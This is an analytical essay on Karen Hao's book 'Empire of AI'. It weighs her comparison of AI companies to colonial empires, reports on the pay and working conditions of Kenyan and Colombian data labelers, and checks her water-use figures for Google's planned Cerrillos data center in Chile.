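# Karen Hao's "Empire of AI": the case that AI companies act like colonial empires

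## What does Hao mean by calling AI companies empires?

*Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI* (Penguin Press, May 2025) is a history of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, by the journalist Karen Hao. Hao argues that OpenAI and its competitors behave like colonial empires.

Hao has a degree in mechanical engineering from MIT and has reported on AI since 2018, for MIT Technology Review and The Wall Street Journal among others. For the book she conducted about 300 interviews with some 260 people, according to *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with her for the website Tech Policy Press. More than 90 were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and about 40 more came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. OpenAI refused to cooperate. According to *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025),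 the company had already refused to speak to Hao for three years after her first profile of it, and its communications team withdrew an invitation to interview staff at headquarters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would not talk to her either, and he criticized the book on social media. The book won the 2025 National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction and the New York Public Library's 2026 Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who reviewed it for The New York Times, called it "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley", which is praise for the reporting more than for the theory of empire.

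Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its stated mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity. The research cost far more than a nonprofit could raise, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Much of the industry's money goes to data centers, buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and need a lot of power and cooling. The models also depend on data workers, whom contractors pay to label, sort or write the material that companies use to train a model or filter its output.

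### The parts of the definition

Hao explains what she means by empire in a paragraph of the book, reproduced in the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao*. European empires, she writes, seized resources that were not their own and exploited conquered peoples, who dug up, grew and processed those resources for the empire's profit. They used racist ideas of their own superiority and modernity to justify the seizures, and sometimes even enticed the conquered into accepting them. They also excused their quest for power by pointing to rival empires. Hao then concedes that AI companies do not engage in "the same overt violence and brutality", a line she repeated in a talk reported in the University of Virginia's *Where the 'Empire of AI' is Leading Us*. She goes on to match each of these features of empire to something in AI.

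The resources are the work of artists and writers, the data of people who post about their lives online, and the land, energy and water that data centers use. In an interview with The Intercept (2026), Hao gave the example of people who put photographs in Flickr albums without imagining that a company would use them to train an image generator. "Seize" fits land better than photographs, because a photographer whose pictures end up in a training set still has them, though she has lost control over their use and perhaps income if the model competes with her. Keoni Mahelona, who works on Māori language technology, offers an answer to this objection in a passage of the book collected in Goodreads' *Empire of AI Quotes*. He told Hao that empires took Indigenous land and made people buy it back on restrictive terms, and that technology companies collect data more or less for free and sell it back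 as a service.

Hao's main examples of labor exploitation are data workers in Kenya and Venezuelans in the middle of an economic collapse, some of whom earned a couple of dollars a day. She also told Kuo (2025), in *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’*, that OpenAI intends to build a technology that replaces labor, since it defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at paid work. Replacing labor may well be a harm, but it doesn't fit easily with the comparison to empires, because an empire needs the labor it exploits, while a company that automates a job no longer needs the worker.

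Colonial powers claimed to be superior and to be bringing civilization, and Hao argues that the promise of AGI for all humanity serves the same purpose. It presents a company's growth as a service to everyone, including people who never asked for it. This is easier to do because the goal is vague. Hao told The Intercept that Altman describes AGI to consumers as an amazing digital assistant and to Congress as something that will cure cancer and eradicate poverty, while OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion. She calls belief in AGI a quasi-religion with two factions, "boomers" who expect utopia and "doomers" who expect devastation, and says both conclude that their own side must control the technology.

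*Too early to tell*, Dessewffy's review of the book, explains how such a belief excuses present harm. If AGI is inevitable and will benefit everybody, then low wages or a strained water supply today matter little compared with the eventual good, and the more distant and abstract that good is, the more it can excuse. Dessewffy also thinks Hao is one-sided here, because she leaves little room for the possibility that optimists formed their views by watching the technology improve. I think both points can be right, because a civilizing mission can be sincere and even partly correct and still excuse harm in the way Hao describes.

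Another reviewer, Delton in *What Now, Humanist?*, doubts that the superiority part fits the people involved. Delton points out that Hao treats a lack of inclusion as an imperial trait of the industry but passes over how young and international OpenAI's leading figures are. Mira Murati was born in Albania, Jakub Pachocki in Poland and Ilya Sutskever in the Soviet Union. This is evidence against a simple racial hierarchy inside the laboratories, but much weaker evidence against the hierarchy Hao cares about most, between the people in those laboratories and the data workers on another continent.

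OpenAI first cast Google as the rival that could not be trusted with AGI. The rival is now usually China. Hao cites a 2024 Washington Post op-ed in which Altman framed the future of AI as a contest between a democratic and an authoritarian version.

In interviews since publication, Hao has added control over the production of knowledge. This made five features in the list she gave Kuo, but by January 2026 she had cut the list to four by combining the mission and the rivalry. The idea was already in the book, though not in the defining paragraph. Hao names knowledge, resources and influence as three axes of power and says that each reinforces the others. jodi7768's *Missing from the Future* cites the book's figure that 91 percent of the best-performing AI models came from industry by 2020, so the people best placed to study the technology increasingly work for the firms that sell it. Hao overstates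 the consequence when she says that companies actively censor any research with inconvenient findings. Her leading example is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which Timnit Gebru co-wrote while at Google. Google tried to suppress the paper, but it became one of the best-known in the field.

### Where the idea came from

The comparison is older than ChatGPT. In *Data colonialism*, the media scholars Couldry and Mejias (2018) proposed that the way companies gather data on people continues the history of colonialism. (Many accounts, including Deck's, date the term to their 2019 book, *The Costs of Connection*, but the article came first.) They start from the slogan that data is the new oil. The article's abstract points out that data, unlike oil, is not found in nature. Somebody has to arrange daily life so that it leaves a record, and then take the record. Mejias and Couldry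 define data colonialism as "an emerging social order, specifically for the appropriation of human life" through digital data (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). In *Making data colonialism liveable*, they defend the colonial label because it brings out two things that might otherwise look incidental. Taking a resource on this scale requires subjecting people to an outside power, and the takers justify it by claiming a superior form of knowledge, as colonizers once appealed to the superior rationality of the West. Hao's account of AGI follows the same pattern.

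Hao was already looking into scholars' claims that AI was repeating colonial history when she read *The Costs of Connection* on her honeymoon in southern Spain. This led to "AI Colonialism", a four-part series for MIT Technology Review on facial recognition and surveillance in South Africa, data labeling in Venezuela, ride-hailing drivers in Indonesia, and an Indigenous couple's efforts in New Zealand to keep control of Māori language data. Hao told Hendrix that the series came out in 2021, but she seems to have misremembered. Her introduction, MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), dates from April 2022, and the Pulitzer Center (2022) described the series as recently published when it announced an event for that May.

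The introduction is more guarded than the book. Hao wrote that it would diminish past traumas to say that the AI industry was repeating colonial violence, and that the industry did not seek to capture land as the conquistadors did. The resource she had in mind was data. Three years later, after ChatGPT had set off a construction boom, the book added land, energy and water. This makes the comparison more literal and easier to check, because people can look up a data center's address and water permit.

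### The East India Company

Hao also told Hendrix that she had originally described the whole industry as one empire, whereas in the book each company is its own empire. She made this change because her argument needs several empires that compete. The British said they were better than the Dutch, the French said they were better than the British, and each used the claim to justify plunder. In her telling, OpenAI turned AGI into a race. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owns, had talked about AGI earlier without treating it as a contest that demanded enormous resources.

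The obvious precedent for a company as an empire is the British East India Company, and Hao described its rise to Hendrix in stages. The Company came to India to trade, on terms that generally benefited both sides. Trade gave it economic leverage, which turned into political leverage. Eventually it could act in its own interest without suffering any consequences, and it ruled with the backing of the British crown. The state then nationalized it, and India formally became a colony. Hao says that company rule lasted a couple of hundred years, but it was closer to one hundred. The Company received its charter in 1600 but began taking large territories only in the mid-eighteenth century, and the crown took over in 1858. If anything, the correction helps her argument, because it shows that a company can trade for a century and a half before it turns to conquest.

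AI companies have clearly reached the trading stage. OpenAI offers foreign governments help with data centers, public services and local start-ups, and in May 2025 Altman was in the Gulf alongside President Trump while such deals were being discussed. The companies' economic leverage is also growing as governments depend more and more on software they rent. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *We need to talk about the gigantism of artificial intelligence* puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion, though a high valuation does not in itself give a company leverage over any particular country. The companies also have political leverage, most visibly in Washington, and Hao points to Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

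But the East India Company also collected taxes, kept an army and administered territory, and no AI company does any of these, at least for now. The American government also seems to be asserting its authority over AI companies rather than letting them outgrow it. In 2026 it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute over the company's objections to domestic surveillance and unsupervised military use of its models, and jodi7768 describes officials insisting that private corporations should not dictate policy. Hao's account does allow for a strong state, since she regards the United States as an empire too and thinks that it and the companies are using each other to expand. But that would make the companies closer to instruments of an empire than to empires themselves, which is a different thesis from the one in her title.

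### Where the comparison strains

Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, gives the fullest response from a historian in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. He writes that an empire is classically defined as a large expansionist polity that rules diverse populations through difference, hierarchy and layers of sovereignty. Chartered companies sometimes held such power, but by the late nineteenth century imperialism was mostly a project of states. He adds that states have since become better at controlling digital firms, as Wu and Jack Goldsmith argued twenty years ago that they could, by blocking services and forcing companies to comply with their orders. He thinks calling corporate power an empire is harmless and may help to mobilize people, but adds little to the analysis. The comparison has been better received in popular history. In 2026, Goalhanger's podcast *Empire* devoted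 an episode to the similarities between OpenAI and the East India Company, in which Anita Anand interviewed Hao.

Hao answers the objection that AI companies don't rule anyone by defining rule more broadly. According to de Haro's *How AI Companies Became Empires*, she holds that the companies govern through the models that generate information, the data centers that reshape local economies without meaningful consent, and the lobbying that bends regulation. These are all forms of power, and nobody voted for some of them. But they fall short of government, because a parliament can ban a chatbot, which is a power colonized people did not have over the East India Company.

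How much this matters depends on what kind of claim Hao is making, and she has not been consistent. The book introduces empire as a "metaphor". De Haro reports that she means a structural comparison, not a metaphor of convenience. In an interview with The Creative Process, she said that the companies "operate exactly like empires of old". The structural comparison is the version worth defending. In it, both empires and AI companies move wealth from many people to a few, give little say to those who bear the burdens, and justify the arrangement by citing a grand mission and a dangerous rival. The lack of conquest refutes the word "exactly" but not this comparison. Hao herself points out another difference that refutes "exactly", which is that the British Empire moved at the pace of ships and AI companies move at the pace of bits.

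A separate objection is that countries hosting data centers may simply be trading some water for taxable industry. Masley (2025) suggests this in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, which is mostly about Hao's figures. He argues that if the trade does not harm access to water, the colonial story of that chapter is false. Hao answered that, apart from the numbers, most of his criticisms came down to philosophical differences. She has given a fuller answer elsewhere, telling the AI Now Institute that poorer countries that hope to gain from such arrangements are "ceding even more power to the richer countries".

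Empires also traded, as the East India Company did, and Slobodian stresses that colonialism worked through exchange and through local middlemen who profited from it. So whether a deal is colonial depends on its terms, including whether residents knew what they were giving up, whether they could refuse, and who got the money. But Hao cannot treat every unequal bargain as the first step toward conquest, because then her thesis could not be tested until it was too late. In Uruguay, the environment ministry kept a planned Google data center's water use secret until a citizen sued, which suggests that residents had not given informed consent. However, the citizen won his case, which would have been unusual in a colony.

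Dessewffy wonders whether Hao has repackaged the ordinary logic of digital capitalism as "empire". He notes that the East India Company is the book's only explicit historical parallel and calls even that one sketchy. Deck, who is much more sympathetic, observes that Hao spends little time on the earlier platforms. Facebook, Amazon and Netflix also chased growth in every country they could reach, and Facebook had the lofty mission of connecting the world. Couldry and Mejias were writing about those companies years before ChatGPT.

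Hao's best defense is that OpenAI changed the scale, because its bet on ever-larger models led the whole industry to seek more data, chips, power and land. Deck agrees that this growth works differently and causes different harms. The mission also differs, since Facebook said that connecting people was good, while OpenAI said that AGI could be catastrophic in the wrong hands and presented itself as the company to trust with it. OpenAI's argument is much closer to the reasoning of rival empires, and it is the part of the comparison that "digital capitalism" does not already cover.

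Slobodian's most awkward question for Hao is who the colonized are. He points out that people under colonial rule knew they were ruled, while most users of these products enjoy them and don't feel subjugated. More than half of Americans also own a share of the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and funds, so they profit from the system that takes their data. He suggests calling such users "digital creoles", partly exploited and partly beneficiaries. This is persuasive for an office worker in Ohio with a retirement account, but it hardly applies to Mophat Okinyi, who earned less than $13 a day in Nairobi reading descriptions of sexual violence so that OpenAI could filter them out.

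## What do the stories of data workers in Kenya and Colombia show?

Okinyi's job existed because OpenAI wanted to sell a text generator that had learned from the open internet. GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, wrote fluently but was prone to producing racist, sexist and violent text. Its training data contained hundreds of billions of words, far too many for people to clean by hand. OpenAI's solution was a classifier, a second AI model that would flag harmful text. Classifiers learn from examples that people have sorted, so in November 2021 OpenAI began sending passages to be sorted by Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi.

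### How the filter works

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's method. It divided harmful text into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and split some of these categories by severity. Sexual content, for example, ranged from medical or educational material, which the filter should let through, to anything involving minors. A labeler had to read a passage closely enough to choose the right level.

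Ordinary use of the models produced too few harmful examples to train a classifier. In a sample of users' prompts, only 0.04 percent involved self-harm. The researchers therefore used GPT-3 to generate more examples, with templates that specified details such as the narrator's age, the kind of self-harm and when it happened. They also took passages from the internet. Once they had a first version of the classifier, they ran it on new text from users and sent labelers the passages that it scored as probably harmful or could not classify with confidence. For rare categories, this found as much as 22 times more harmful text, which improved the classifier but meant that labelers had to read more of that text.

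The finished filter checks a chatbot's output before the user sees it, and OpenAI can also use it to remove toxic text from later models' training data. The labeling required judgment. For example, one Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify a story in which a rape victim later seems to consent, and the document containing her question has no answer.

### What Okinyi says the work did to him

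Okinyi was a quality analyst on the sexual content team, checking other labelers' work. Hao gives his workload as 15,000 pieces a month, or nearly 700 per working day. That is hard to reconcile with the lower figures in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), the TIME investigation that first exposed the contract. Three workers told Perrigo that they labeled 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and Sama put the number at 70. It may partly explain the gap that an analyst reviews several people's output. The passages were also very short at first, no more than two sentences, and later grew to five or six paragraphs.

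Hao told Okinyi's story before the book, in a 2023 Wall Street Journal podcast episode, *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT*. He had recently married a neighbor and doted on her young daughter. After months of reading descriptions of child abuse, he kept his distance from the girl because seeing her reminded him of the texts. He didn't tell his wife what the job was. One day she asked him to bring fish home for dinner, and he bought three pieces, one for each of them. When he got home, she and her daughter had moved out. She told him he had changed and she no longer understood him. TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* adds that he suffered from insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. He is proud of having helped make ChatGPT safe, though he wonders whether what he got in return was worth it.

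Okinyi's wife declined to comment, and his account alone can't establish why the marriage failed. But other workers also reported psychological harm. All four of the Sama workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. A man on the violence team told Hao that he had nightmares and couldn't sleep without his brother beside him. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), which Okinyi co-wrote, cites the substantial research literature on how traumatic material harms content moderators. These sources don't show how common illness was among workers on the OpenAI project.

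Sama said its workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. The workers said sessions were rare because managers wanted more output, and Okinyi recalled a counselor who asked him how his day had been. A Sama spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company's leadership had not known of the psychological impact. But Sama was paying the labelers a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was so explicit, so its leadership could have guessed.

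### Where the $12.50 went

TIME and The Wall Street Journal agree that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, but they differ on how much the workers received. Perrigo, who had payslips, reports take-home pay of between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama told him the range was $1.46 to $3.74, which is almost identical to Hao's range of about $1.50 to $3.75. Richard Mathenge, who led Okinyi's team, told CMSWire that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour. Okinyi earned less than $13 a day, or at most $1.44 an hour over a nine-hour shift, which fits TIME's figures.

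Sama's defense is that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. That is a fair point, since no outsourcing firm passes its whole fee on to its staff, but by Perrigo's count the fee was six to nine times the workers' take-home pay. OpenAI's answers are less satisfactory. It said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it hadn't known how little of the fee the workers received. It told CMSWire it believed the contractors were getting $12.50 an hour, which would have left Sama nothing for an office or managers. OpenAI could have written a minimum wage for the labelers into the contract.

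The pay was low but not extreme by local standards. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. Perrigo compares this with the labelers' take-home pay, so taxes may account for some of the difference. The labelers therefore earned roughly the legal minimum for an ordinary office job, though they had to read material that receptionists don't.

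### Piecework in Colombia

Unlike the Nairobi workers, the Venezuelan refugee in Hao's book, Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, has no shifts or monthly salary. She signed up for Appen, an online platform that pays people to label data, while she was a student hoping for a well-paid job in the oil industry. Then Venezuela's economy collapsed, and her side job became her living. She moved to Colombia and kept labeling. Tasks appeared without warning and went to whoever claimed them first. Fuentes told Hao that she once missed a lucrative task because she was out for a walk, and afterwards avoided going out on weekdays.

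Unlike an employer who pays by the hour, a platform that pays by the task doesn't pay workers while they wait for tasks, and it can keep signing people up even when there is too little work to go around. Workers respond by watching the screen for longer, which leaves them less time to study or look for another job and makes them more dependent on the platform.

The same thing happens in Kenya. In WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), Joan Kinyua, a former labeler and president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, described sitting at a laptop for hours without knowing when a task would come. The article also reports a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, in which the women averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month. Workers for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, told CBS News that Remotasks sometimes closed their accounts the day before payday for supposed violations.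 Scale AI said it paid for all work that followed its guidelines. In March 2024, as workers began to complain publicly, Remotasks shut down in Kenya and locked everyone out.

### Does the pay gap reflect a hierarchy of human worth?

Hao told Hendrix that she sees "no clear reason" why OpenAI should give its researchers million-dollar packages and treat Okinyi's work as worth $2 an hour. She calls the difference in pay purely ideological, a sign of the same belief in superiority that she finds in empires.

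But the pay gap has a fairly clear explanation. Very few people can do frontier AI research, and laboratories bid against each other to hire them. Kenya has high unemployment and many educated English speakers who need work, as Hao pointed out in 2023. These conditions can produce an enormous pay gap even if nobody involved thinks Kenyans are inferior. OpenAI paid $12.50 for the work, and Sama, not OpenAI, set the $2 wage.

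Still, the market only explains why OpenAI could get the work so cheaply, not why it failed to find out what the workers earned. Most labelers made about $240 a month with the bonus, so doubling the pay of all three dozen for five months would have cost roughly $43,000, a trivial sum for a company with Microsoft's backing. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, used to argue that paying far above local rates would distort the local labor market, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. That may be a real concern for a large employer, but raising the pay of three dozen people could hardly distort Nairobi's labor market.

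The better evidence for a hierarchy is the low status of data work. Tighanimine and colleagues cite research in which computer scientists regard it as "silly work" and building models as the real work. This is close to the attitude Hao describes, but colonial ideology ranked kinds of people rather than kinds of work.

Dessewffy objects that Hao blames AI companies for conditions they did not create. The world economy was already unequal when the companies arrived, though they use that inequality and sometimes make it worse. He is right about Fuentes, whose prospects disappeared when Venezuela's economy collapsed and who survived on data work. He also thinks such work gives people limited but real agency, so "exploitation" is too simple a word for it.

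The end of the OpenAI contract supports him. Sama canceled the project in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule, saying that OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories. OpenAI attributed the request to a miscommunication. Managers told some workers that the real reason was a TIME story about Sama's work for Facebook. When Sama told the labelers that it wanted to spare them such content, one recalled answering that "it was a way to provide for our families," an objection that anyone who thinks OpenAI should simply have stayed out of Kenya has to address. Most of the labelers moved to lower-paying projects without the bonus, and others lost their jobs.

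However, a job can be better than the alternatives and still be exploitative, if the employer uses workers' lack of better options to impose terms they would otherwise refuse. Some of the terms also had nothing to do with poverty, such as keeping information from workers. Okinyi's colleagues did not know at first that they were working for OpenAI. For their 2026 study, Tighanimine and colleagues used European data protection law to obtain moderators' employment contracts and nondisclosure agreements, which the outsourcing firms had never given them. So the charge of exploitation holds up whether or not Hao is right about what the companies believe.

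### Organizing, lawsuits and legislation

In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed what the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union. Okinyi was among the organizers, and that July he and two former colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament to regulate the industry. The Data Labelers Association grew from 800 members in October 2025 (AFP, 2025) to 1,100 by June 2026. The association says one outsourcing firm, CloudFactory, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. This modest gain suggests how insecure the work was before. Fairwork, a research project that rates employers, initially found that Sama met none of its standards. Sama made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, then fell to 3 in the next assessment.

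The main lawsuits concern Facebook moderation, not OpenAI's filter. More than 180 moderators are suing Meta for $1.6 billion over pay, conditions and dismissals, and court-ordered mediation failed in October 2023, according to Coda Story. Meta argued that a Kenyan labor court had no jurisdiction over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators, but the courts have allowed the case to proceed. In 2026 another 30 moderators sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, as Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. These cases will help decide whether client companies can leave all responsibility for workers to their contractors.

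Workers can also lose their jobs when a client leaves. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, a statement by the labor rights group Equidem, accuses Meta of walking away from documented harms instead of correcting them. WageIndicator ran its survey amid these layoffs, and nine out of ten respondents said they were worried about their future. The sample was small and consisted entirely of volunteers, but the pay figures are consistent with the earlier reporting. Respondents averaged about $200 a month from their main platform or employer. Most earned at least the minimum wage for comparable jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover living and working costs.

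Companies such as Mercor now recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers for AI models, at far higher rates than other labelers earn. Hao predicted this, writing that "more highly educated people become ventriloquists for chatbots" while the poorest lose out. Education alone does not get Kenyans the better-paid work, since most of WageIndicator's respondents had a bachelor's degree. The unpleasant work also continues. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, from March 2026, describes a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job impersonating AI sex bots.

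Kenya's politicians are hesitant to regulate the outsourcing industry because they want to keep it. In a court petition against a business bill, 35 tech workers said the president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. The majority leader in the National Assembly has since presented an amendment that would recognize remote and outsourced workers as employees, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It is aimed at people who work for outsourcing firms, as Okinyi did, but it would not help them hold a client such as OpenAI responsible if only the contractor counted as their employer. Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* reports that gig workers have asked the government to change three clauses of the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024, which they say favor foreign investors over local workers. A separate AI bill has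 stalled. Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026) reports that a Senate committee recommended in December 2026 that the Senate drop the bill and wait for a national policy. So far the courts have done more than parliament. Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* describes a 2026 ruling that gives outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements where they work.

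## Were Hao's claims about water and minerals in Chile and Uruguay right?

Hao's comparison also depends on AI companies' use of land, water and minerals, which she covers in the chapter "Plundered Earth". The chapter's main South American examples are two data centers that Google proposed before the AI boom, one in Chile and one in Uruguay.

### Google's plan for Cerrillos

Cerrillos is a municipality of about 88,000 people on the edge of Santiago. In July 2019 Google applied, through a subsidiary, to build a $200 million data center there, with cooling towers that would evaporate water to carry heat away from the servers. According to the ruling of Santiago's environmental court, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), Google planned to pump groundwater from three wells on its own site, using rights it already held to an aquifer beneath the capital. The company modeled the effect on the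 aquifer over 30 years at a maximum draw of 169 liters a second.

Central Chile had been in a severe drought since 2010. In November 2019 the water authority banned new rights to this aquifer because existing claims exceeded what the aquifer could supply, but older rights like Google's remained valid.

According to the book, MOSACAT, a local environmental group, found the 169-liter figure by searching all 347 pages of Google's filing. García Domínguez (2025) reports in *Los centros de datos como centros de conflictos* that the group requested a formal public consultation one day after the deadline. It then organized its own non-binding vote, in which most participants opposed the project.

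The water authority also objected. On January 31, 2020, it said Google had not ruled out serious harm, since Google's own model showed a 60-centimeter fall in the water level. The environmental assessment service asked for a clarification, and a week later the authority changed its mind. It reasoned that the previous owners of the water rights had never paid the fee for leaving them unused, so they had presumably been pumping the water already, and Google would merely replace them. It admitted that it had no field data to confirm this. The regional commission approved the data center later that month, in a 50-minute session in which it backed three projects, according to La Tercera's *Google Chile*.

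The municipality and a group of residents sued. When Google announced in 2022 that it would switch to air cooling, all but one resident, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, dropped out. She won in February 2024. The court found that the regulators had not properly ruled out harm to the aquifer, annulled part of the permit, and ordered a new assessment that took climate change into account.

WIRED reported that Google halted the project, but in the September 2024 statement carried by Reuters, Google only dropped the 2020 application and promised to start again "at this same location" with air cooling. It has since done so. In October 2026 the assessment service decided that the new version does not need an environmental assessment, according to BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026). OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center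 en Cerrillos* (2026) explains that the service decided this because the site's 44 diesel engines are only for backup. The dispute has since moved on from cooling water. In November MOSACAT and another group complained to the regional council about noise, heat and the risk of diesel leaking into the aquifer, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026).

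### The thousandfold error

The book said that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population of Cerrillos. Hao converted the 169 liters a second to 5,329,584,000 liters a year and divided that by 5,097,946 liters, her figure for household use in Cerrillos in 2019, to get 1,045. The household figure came from the municipal water utility, SMAPA, in reply to a freedom of information request, but it was in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters. Households in Cerrillos had used about 5.1 billion liters, so the true ratio is 1.045.

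Masley found the mistake by checking the calculation in the book's endnotes. The figure implies that each resident uses about 0.16 liters of water a day, less than a glass, whereas reading it in cubic meters gives a plausible 159 liters. He also found in a SMAPA study that sales across its whole system were 54.1 million cubic meters in 2019. Cerrillos accounts for about a tenth of that, which matches Hao's number if the unit is cubic meters.

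Hao told Masley in the comments under his post that the number had looked strange to her, so her Chilean collaborator had asked SMAPA whether it was in cubic meters. SMAPA never replied. Chilean journalists and organizations who had followed the dispute then corroborated the number, and she kept it in the book.

They were probably not an independent check, because a similar mistake was already circulating in Chile. García Domínguez quotes a 2020 article by the investigative outlet CIPER, which claimed that the data center would use in 24 hours what the households of Cerrillos use in a year. At most, the data center would draw 14.6 million liters a day, or about 183 liters for each of 80,000 people, which is what they use in a day. But in October 2024, before the book came out, an AFP report carried by TerraDaily made a roughly correct comparison, describing the planned water use as equal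 to that of the suburb's inhabitants.

In a post dated December 17, 2025, Hao (2025) corrected the book, thanked Masley and took full responsibility. In the revised sentence, she writes that the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos" over a year.

A smaller problem remains after the correction because Hao still describes the water as potable, and the book says Google would take it from "Cerrillos's public water source". The court record describes raw groundwater from Google's own wells, with enough minerals that Google considered building a treatment plant. Masley also assumes a public supply when he adds the data center's use to demand on the municipal system. Google would not have drawn on the utility's pipes, although the water authority expected Google's pumping to lower the water level in other people's wells.

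### How much water would Google have used?

In her corrected ratio, Hao assumes that the Cerrillos data center would draw its maximum amount of water every second of the year. Masley thinks it would have used far less. Google's site in The Dalles, Oregon, was allowed to draw about the same amount per day but used 275 million gallons in a year, roughly a fifth of its limit. Masley therefore estimates that Cerrillos would have used about a million gallons a day.

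Masley also makes an arithmetic mistake. He correctly converts a million gallons a day to 3.8 million liters, but gives the annual total as 1.767 billion liters when it should be 1.39 billion. He had already rounded up the daily figure, since exactly a fifth of the maximum would be 1.07 billion liters a year. The table compares these estimates with household use in Cerrillos and with total sales by the municipal system, which serves about 650,000 people.

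| Assumed draw | Liters a year | Share of Cerrillos household use | Share of municipal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, all year (Hao) | 5.33 billion | 105% | 9.8% |
| One million gallons a day (Masley, recalculated) | 1.39 billion | 27% | 2.6% |
| Exactly a fifth of the maximum | 1.07 billion | 21% | 2.0% |

Hao says she did not use a discount because there is no scientific consensus on how large it should be, and any choice would be speculation. She also says companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it sought a 48 percent increase for three data centers in Aragon, Spain, citing rising temperatures.

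These are good reasons to report the maximum, but not to calculate a year's use from it. Data centers use most of their cooling water on the hottest days. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, a study of American data centers, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found that use on the peak day is often six times the daily average.

García Domínguez cites a claim that Google's older data center in Quilicura, in northern Santiago, has rights to 50 liters of water a second, or about 1.58 billion liters a year. It consumed a quarter of that amount, 397 million liters, in 2023, according to Google figures in BNamericas' *What's next for Google's new Chilean datacenter*. The comparison is rough because Google's figure excludes water that the site returns, and AFP put the site's use at about a billion liters. But even AFP's number is well below the maximum, so Masley is right that Hao's ratio reflects the most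 water that could be used rather than expected use.

### Withdrawal and consumption

Hao's second correction concerns AI's water use worldwide. Her book said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Her source, *Making AI Less Thirsty*, a study from the University of California, Riverside, projected that AI would withdraw that amount, or 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a source, while consumption is the part that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates. The study projected consumption of 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters, about 9 percent of the withdrawal.

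The two figures differ so much because the study included water taken in by the power plants that supply AI's electricity. Many of these plants take in large amounts for cooling and return most of it. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks this off-site water should not count toward data centers' footprint, since people rarely count it for other industries.

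Hao replaced "consume" with "use", changed the comparison with the UK from consumption to withdrawal, and explained that the total includes power generation. The paragraph is now accurate, but it would be clearer if it also gave the consumption figure, because few readers will guess that "use" includes water that goes back to the river.

Masley's point that 90 percent of the water returns to its source is also easy to misapply, because it describes a global total that is mostly power plant cooling. The water that a data center uses on site mostly evaporates. Han and colleagues estimate that American data centers consume about 75 percent of the water they withdraw, compared with 12 percent for other users of public systems. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives 70 to 90 percent for data centers and 5 to 15 percent for homes. Han and colleagues' baseline projection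 is that American data centers will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons a year by 2030 and consume 60 to 110 billion. That would be at most 1.1 percent of what public water systems withdraw, but 4 to 7 percent of what those systems' users consume.

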